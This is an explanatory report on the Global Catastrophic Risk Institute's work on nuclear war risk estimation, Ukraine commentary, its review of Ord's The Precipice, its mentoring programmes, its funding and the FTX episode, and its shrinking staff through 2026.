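Here λ is the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, P₁ is the chance that one does, P₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ is the chance that this grows into full-scale war. Hellman estimated λ at 0.06 and P₁ at 0.33 from history. He had no historical data for P₂ and P₃, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. Multiplying the four gives a yearly risk between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The range is wide, but breaking the risk into steps shows where the uncertainty lies, and governments could intervene at each step. Baum and colleagues add that even λ and P₁ are uncertain,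 since Hellman had only three possible starting events to count.

GCRI's own model covers 14 scenarios on two main branches:

λ_NW = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

λ_NW is the total yearly rate of nuclear war. On the first branch, a state facing a threat other than a nuclear attack deliberately strikes first. λ_T is the rate of such threats, and P_T is the chance that one leads to a strike. On the second branch, a state retaliates because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. λ_F is the rate of these false beliefs, and P_F is the chance that a state acts on one. International tension can raise all four numbers at once, which is why crises are so dangerous. If each number doubled, λ_NW would quadruple.

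The model comes with a list of 60 historical incidents but no final probability. To calculate one, the authors would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. In 1962, for example, American forces dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov narrowly prevented its launch, while in others the crew never came close to firing.

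Baum returned to these problems after the invasion of Ukraine in *How to evaluate the risk of nuclear war*, an article for BBC Future. As he summarized in his forum post, much of the relevant information is secret, the only precedent took place in circumstances that no longer exist, and an estimate can go out of date within days. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster, cut his estimate of the chance that Russia would attack Ukraine from 65% to 25% in mid-February, after tensions seemed to ease. Russia invaded less than two weeks later. Baum did not think this made de Neufville a bad forecaster, and one forecast is not enough to show that he was.

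### Commenting on Ukraine

The same post shows how GCRI thought a generalist could help in a crisis. Baum warned that caring about the long-term future is a weak basis for specific policy advice. He wrote that he had dropped several of his own ideas after finding that they were bad or that specialists had already acted on them. He concentrated on obscure topics he knew well, such as false alarms from asteroids and solar storms, and on how NATO should balance support for Ukraine against the risk of escalation.

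He put little weight on probability estimates when advising readers worried about their own safety. He suggested that anyone who could leave a major city with very little trouble might as well go, and that everyone else should make ordinary emergency plans and follow experts on nuclear forces such as Hans Kristensen and Pavel Podvig. He also urged donors to help fill the gap left by the MacArthur Foundation, which was winding down its nuclear security programme. He thought groups of experts already in place could best use the opportunities a crisis creates.

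By autumn he had become more willing to speak up. His Twitter threads covered the chance of escalation, ways to lower it, the effects of a nuclear war and why a radiological "dirty bomb" would be no cause for panic. GCRI lists resulting coverage by Newsweek, Sky News, Times Radio and Australia's ABC, as well as a *Miami Herald* story that 28 other newspapers also ran. It considers the campaign a success and believes it improved public understanding. The list is good evidence that journalists were interested, but GCRI offers no evidence of what readers learned.

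One item on the list is Baum's rebuttal to Podvig, who had argued that nuclear strikes are too rare to calculate a meaningful probability. Baum answered that this was true only of methods that count past cases, and that people could still hold a subjective probability and revise it as news arrived. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* sides mostly with Podvig. It points out that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at one in 100, and nobody can show which of them was right. It also argues that outsiders will probably guess too high, because Russia makes its threats in public while much of the de-escalation happens in private.

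They advise thinking about the possible routes to nuclear use and making each one less attractive. GCRI's model does something close to this, and Baum and colleagues had already written that it is useful without any numbers. The remaining disagreement is about whether to add them. As Brookings says, a single forecast about a unique event is nearly impossible to check, but governments still have to decide how much effort to devote to each route, and they cannot do that without some view of which is more likely. Some nuclear specialists have since become more open to forecasting. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) argue that it can help people understand and manage escalation.

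### The disagreement with Toby Ord

Baum's review of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, brings these arguments together. Baum praised the book's depth, scholarship and readability but, according to GCRI, thought that Ord concentrated too much on the most extreme catastrophes, was too confident that civilization would recover from lesser ones, and misused quantitative risk analysis.

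Ord argues that extinction would destroy humanity's whole future, whereas the survivors of a smaller disaster could rebuild. His example is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending its civilization. He gives numbers, including a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, because a word like "small" means different things to different readers. He also warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

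The first two disputes both depend on whether civilization would reliably recover from anything short of the most extreme catastrophes. If it would, it makes sense to concentrate on the extremes. Baum has the better case, because few people in rich countries could now live off the land as most medieval Europeans did. No advanced global civilization has ever collapsed, so neither side has direct evidence. That uncertainty is a reason to take collapse seriously, because someone who gives even odds to w being 0 and w being 0.2 should treat a collapse as a tenth as bad as extinction.

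Ord has a stronger case on numbers. Baum defended subjective probabilities against Podvig, so he presumably objects to how Ord uses them, and precise-looking figures can give guesses too much authority. But GCRI's own nuclear paper lists setting priorities among risks as a reason to estimate probabilities. Baum declines to give any in his natural-risk paper, so readers cannot tell whether solar storms deserve more attention than pandemics, or either of them more than nuclear war. Rough estimates with a clear warning about their uncertainty would have been more useful to them.

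### Climate change and space

Two shorter pieces apply GCRI's wider view of catastrophe to policy. *Doing better on climate change*, another forum post, relates climate change to other global catastrophic risks, argues for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and explains which activities do so effectively. Its argument does not depend on climate change being able to end civilization. GCRI described that potential as highly uncertain and controversial when it introduced a later paper by comparing climate change with nuclear winter. The other piece, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, warns that governments and companies are now setting the pattern for human activity in space and may carry wasteful habits there from Earth. It proposes five points for a sustainable policy. Its emphasis differs from Baum's natural-risk paper, which treats expansion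 into space as civilization's greatest opportunity. This kind of range of views within GCRI's own work prompted its statement on pluralism that year.

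## How did GCRI mentor newcomers and pay for its work, and what happened next?

GCRI wrote in its 2022 statement on pluralism that people naturally hold a variety of views about global catastrophic risk, and that considering a range of them leads to a better understanding of the risks and what to do about them. It wanted to support a field with room for many kinds of difference. The *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies*, which a group of researchers drew up at a May 2023 workshop of the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was blunter, acknowledging that the field was not yet as pluralistic as it needed to be.

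A field that only a few kinds of people can enter is unlikely to include many views. GCRI's most practical contribution to opening the field to more kinds of people was its advice to newcomers.

### The Advising and Collaboration Program

GCRI had run the Advising and Collaboration Program every year since 2019. Anyone could take part by sending a short email about their interests. GCRI then tried to arrange a video or phone call, where they could ask how to study global catastrophic risks or find work on them. Some people wanted only that conversation. GCRI introduced others to fellow participants or to people in its professional network, and it invited a few interested and well-suited people to work on its own projects.

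| Year | Inquiries | People spoken to | Introductions | Countries | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 | 24 | 12 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 22 | Over 26 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 54 | 15 | 3 |
| 2024 | 28 | 23 | 16 | 13 | 3 |

GCRI's annual report for 2022 states that GCRI spoke with 54 respondents that year, but GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) reports 54 calls with 48 people, so a few people must have had more than one call.

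The number of inquiries fell every year after 2021, but this is weaker evidence of declining interest than the totals alone suggest, because GCRI counted responses over about five months in 2022, eight weeks in 2023 and seven weeks in 2024. The open calls drew roughly 3.4, 5.4 and 4.1 responses a week in those years. Most people probably write soon after a call goes out, which raises the weekly rates for the shorter rounds, but the rates don't suggest that interest had disappeared. The 2021 total was also unusually high. It was 25% above that of any earlier year, so the previous record was about 77, close to the 2022 figure.

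In 2022, GCRI spoke to 66% of the people who wrote to it, compared with 82% to 86% in the other three years. It gives no reason for the lower share. The team had just lost Robert de Neufville, but an even smaller team spoke to 86% in 2023, when fewer people wrote.

AI was the most popular subject in 2022. GCRI counted 11 people interested in AI ethics, 10 in AI policy, 7 in AI governance and 5 in AI scenarios. Another 17 wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk in general, 7 were interested in pandemics and biosecurity, and 5 in nuclear security. Fewer asked about subjects such as asteroids, AI in Africa and the aftermath of catastrophes. GCRI wrote in its annual report that most participants were interested in AI ethics, AI policy or nuclear war risk, but these counts do not quite fit that description. Those three categories add up to 26 of the 73 people who wrote. Adding the other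 two AI categories makes 38, just over half, if nobody was counted twice.

Most of the people who contacted GCRI in 2022 lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, but others were in countries such as Rwanda, Nepal and the Philippines. The emphasis on AI grew in 2023, when about half the participants were pursuing careers in AI governance. GCRI had made this a theme of the round and attributed the demand partly to the sudden prominence of language models.

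These figures don't measure whether the advice changed anyone's career. GCRI published testimonials from six participants in the 2021 round, but satisfied people are the most likely to provide them. It would have learned more by asking everyone a year or two later where they worked and whether a call or an introduction had helped them get there. Some doubt would remain even then, because people who write to a think tank about global catastrophe are already motivated and might have entered the field anyway. Comparing the 48 people GCRI spoke to in 2022 with the 25 it did not would have the same problem, since those who never had a call may have been less motivated.

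However, the programme took little time to run. If each of the 54 calls took an hour, plus another hour for preparation and follow-up, the total would be 108 hours, or less than three weeks of one person's time. The programme would be worth that time if it helped even a handful of people.

### Fellows and outside mentoring

The Fellowship Program is firmer evidence that some of these contacts led to work. GCRI started the program in late 2021 because it had so many good collaborators that year. GCRI (2021) named 12 Fellows from seven countries, ranging from undergraduates to senior professionals. They had contributed to research, policy outreach and programme development. Eight had taken part in that year's advising round and two more in earlier rounds.

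GCRI had only four Fellows in 2022 and acknowledged that it had collaborated with fewer people. Two had come through the advising programme, one in 2021 and one in 2022. The Fellows worked on nuclear war risk, misinformation, public health and mapping possible AGI scenarios.

One of the 2022 Fellows was Andreas Vilhelmsson, a researcher in occupational and environmental medicine at Lund University in Sweden. Baum (2023) reported in *August 2023 Newsletter* that he and Vilhelmsson later published a paper in the *Journal of Public Health Policy* on nuclear winter, the severe disruption of the global environment that a large nuclear war might cause. They argue that public health could do a lot to understand and reduce the harm to human health but has so far done little, and they set out an agenda for research and policy. The paper is the clearest case of the 2022 Fellowship leading to something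 other people can read and use. The collaboration was also a sensible use of a small institute, because it combined Baum's knowledge of the risk with Vilhelmsson's knowledge of the profession they wanted to reach.

GCRI also helped other organisations with mentoring, and McKenna Fitzgerald did much of this work. She mentored women, non-binary and transgender people through Magnify Mentoring (formerly WANBAM). In 2022 she also began mentoring for Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security, and Conflict Transformation (WCAPS) and helping with the organisation itself. GCRI also assisted the mentorship programmes of the Swiss and Cambridge existential risk initiatives, CHERI and CERI. It had found mentors for both through its contacts in 2021, and Baum gave an introductory talk at the opening of CHERI's summer research programme in July 2022. GCRI does not say how many people it mentored in these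 ways.

### Who paid for GCRI

GCRI reported an annual budget of about $400,000 at the end of 2021 and about $350,000 a year later. In 2021 it had enough money in reserve to last until the beginning of 2023, and in 2022 it had enough to last until early 2024.

The largest known gift for 2022 came from Gordon Irlam, who gave $200,000 for work on AI. GCRI planned to use it to continue some earlier projects and support the pool of people able to work on AI and global catastrophic risk, among other things. Irlam also supported the 2022 advising round.

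His $200,000 equals half of the larger budget figure and 57% of the smaller one. His actual share of GCRI's 2022 spending could be lower or higher, because grant years and budget years may not match. GCRI was still working on his projects in December, so it may have spent some of the money in 2023. If it carried over a quarter, for example, his share of a $350,000 budget would fall to 43%. GCRI may also have spent some of his earlier gifts in 2022, which would raise his share. In any of these cases, one person was paying for a very large part of GCRI's work.

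Irlam had supported GCRI's AI work every year since 2019, which is unusually steady funding for a small nonprofit. But a gift for AI is hard to use for anything else, so GCRI presumably had to pay for its commentary on Ukraine with other money. To do more public engagement across many risks, it would need donors who gave general support.

Some of that came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants on behalf of wealthy donors. The fund lists a general grant of $15,000 to GCRI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in the first half of 2022, which would cover about two weeks of GCRI's budget. Baum announced in *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* that, in another round, Tallinn gave $90,000 and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $50,000. According to the EA Forum, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 through the fund by June 2022.

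When Irlam gave GCRI $250,000 for its AI work in 2019, GCRI called the gift a first step towards raising $1.5 million to begin scaling up. GCRI's next priority was to employ Tony Barrett full-time. At the end of 2021 it still hoped to expand, but a year later it asked only for enough money to continue at its current size.

### The FTX money it did not get

GCRI depended on a few large donors and had good reason to welcome another. The FTX Future Fund briefly seemed to be the biggest potential donor in the field, but it turned down a proposal that GCRI sent in March 2022. In September, someone approached GCRI about a project that the fund would pay for, and GCRI declined because the project did not suit it. FTX collapsed two months later amid allegations of fraud, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

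GCRI therefore received nothing from the fund, but it does not claim credit for this. In its statement on the ethics of funding sources, GCRI disclosed both contacts and admitted that it had never considered whether taking the money might be inappropriate. It thought it should have been more cautious because cryptocurrency was volatile, had links to crime and environmental damage, and could hurt ordinary investors who did not understand it. Ben Delo, an earlier cryptocurrency donor to the field with ties to the Future Fund's staff, had also stopped his funding after US prosecutors charged him with failing to prevent money laundering.

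Organisations that had taken the fund's money now faced clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's creditors try to recover what it paid out before it failed. If GCRI had received $200,000 and spent half of it by November, it would have had to freeze the remaining $100,000 and might have had to repay the $100,000 it had spent, more than three months of its budget.

Accepting bad money can also harm people outside the organisation. GCRI gives the example of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whose gifts to scientists could restore his reputation and so help him cause more harm. A donor may also have a stake in the results, as when fossil fuel companies pay for climate research. GCRI accepts that reasonable people will disagree about which money to refuse. For example, Amnesty International refuses government money because it campaigns on human rights, while GCRI is happy to take it.

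The statement ends with four commitments:

- GCRI will favour funders who do not pose these risks and ethical problems.
- It will examine funders in proportion to how much they might give, since it cannot investigate everyone who donates through its website.
- It will refuse money that poses significant risks or ethical problems, using its judgment because it has no precise formula.
- It will work with others in the field to maintain high standards.

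The second commitment would have made the most difference in March 2022. A grant from the Future Fund could easily have been one of GCRI's largest, so GCRI would have had to look into it. GCRI would probably have found the general problems with cryptocurrency and the connection to Delo, but almost certainly not the fraud, which FTX's own investors had missed.

Those findings probably would not have led GCRI to refuse the money. GCRI explicitly rejects a ban on cryptocurrency donors, and McCaleb, one of its supporters, helped found the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar. Nothing in the statement suggests that his money was a problem. But GCRI does not explain how it would tell a sound cryptocurrency donor from an unsound one, which anyone weighing an offer from FTX before its collapse needed to know. The commitments would probably have made GCRI more careful about accepting the grant.

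Financial precautions might have protected GCRI better. It could have capped the share of its budget that came from any new donor, or spent a new donor's money slowly and kept the rest in reserve. Neither precaution requires detecting fraud. The statement includes no such precautions, perhaps because a cap would be difficult for an institute that already relied on one person for about half its income. This dependence also makes the third commitment hard to keep, since a group with a year's reserves and few donors has a strong reason to think well of anyone who offers it money.

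GCRI chose to disclose its failed application and its own lack of caution. This was valuable because it gave other groups a reason to examine how they had made the same mistake.

### A smaller institute

Andrea Owe left GCRI at the end of 2022, after two years on the staff and six publications. Fitzgerald left in January 2023, which GCRI had not mentioned in its annual report a few weeks earlier. Only the two founders remained. GCRI had lost its main ethicist and the person who had done most of its outside mentoring, while it was considering more public work.

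The departures also made GCRI a poor example of the pluralism it had called for. That January, GCRI acknowledged that its team was now all White men from very similar backgrounds and said it was not happy about this. Diversity and inclusion was one of five themes in its advising round that summer. Two of the three Fellows for 2023 came from new organisations working on global catastrophic risk in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world.

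GCRI called 2023 a relatively quiet year of learning and transition. Live Forever Club, a website that summarised its annual report, lists two papers for the year, compared with nine publications in 2022. One was the nuclear winter paper with Vilhelmsson. The other proposed an "all-hazards" policy, under which governments would address several catastrophic risks together. Public engagement was also modest. Baum wrote about housing and climate change for *City Limits*, a New York news outlet, and argued in *The Jersey Journal* against widening a turnpike. By contrast, GCRI's commentary on nuclear war had drawn international coverage the previous autumn.

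In late 2024 Barrett became a senior technical adviser at the US Department of Homeland Security, in the part of its cybersecurity agency that manages risks to infrastructure. The job prevented him from continuing as GCRI's director of research, so he became a senior adviser to the institute, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that they had considered closing the institute. He said it was small partly because people in the field preferred to fund and study one risk at a time, but he took full responsibility and wrote that they could have done a lot differently.

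Even with fewer staff, GCRI produced five publications in 2024, including a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists about the origin of COVID-19. It carried out the survey with Nemesys Insights. Outside partners had always let GCRI do more than its staff could manage alone, and they now mattered even more.

GCRI moved to a new website after that report and remained active in 2025 and 2026, with Baum still its executive director. In March 2026 it published a collection of articles by outside experts on pursuing world peace. In August, Baum and four specialists in military affairs and international security published a report on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk, including through their research, environmental damage and disaster relief. Baum also wrote commentaries on AI, the war in Ukraine and the war in Iran.

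The advising programme also survived. In *Bio*, Baum says it has supported over 300 people in seven years. That is just about possible if he means people GCRI spoke to. GCRI spoke to 195 people from 2021 to 2024 and at most 80 in the programme's first two years, so it would have had to speak to at least 26 in 2025. The total is easier to reach if it includes people who only wrote in.

The largest change was in Baum's view of whom GCRI should talk to. In April 2025, out of concern about the Trump administration, he began publishing a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk. In July 2026 he wrote that his own career had in some respects contributed to democratic decline (Baum, 2026). He argued that experts like him had given politically neutral advice directly to officials, which left out ordinary citizens and did nothing to build the political strength needed to resist officials who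 went wrong. He now wanted experts to help citizens organise.

This goes well beyond the 2022 plan, which was mainly to explain risks to the public. Baum's evidence includes the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War, and climate campaigners who failed with an insider strategy in the 2010s and succeeded after they turned to grassroots organising. He also gives a counterexample, public opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks rests on mistaken ideas about the risks of different energy sources. Citizens who organise around a mistake can make a risk worse, so his strategy still depends on experts who can explain the risks well.
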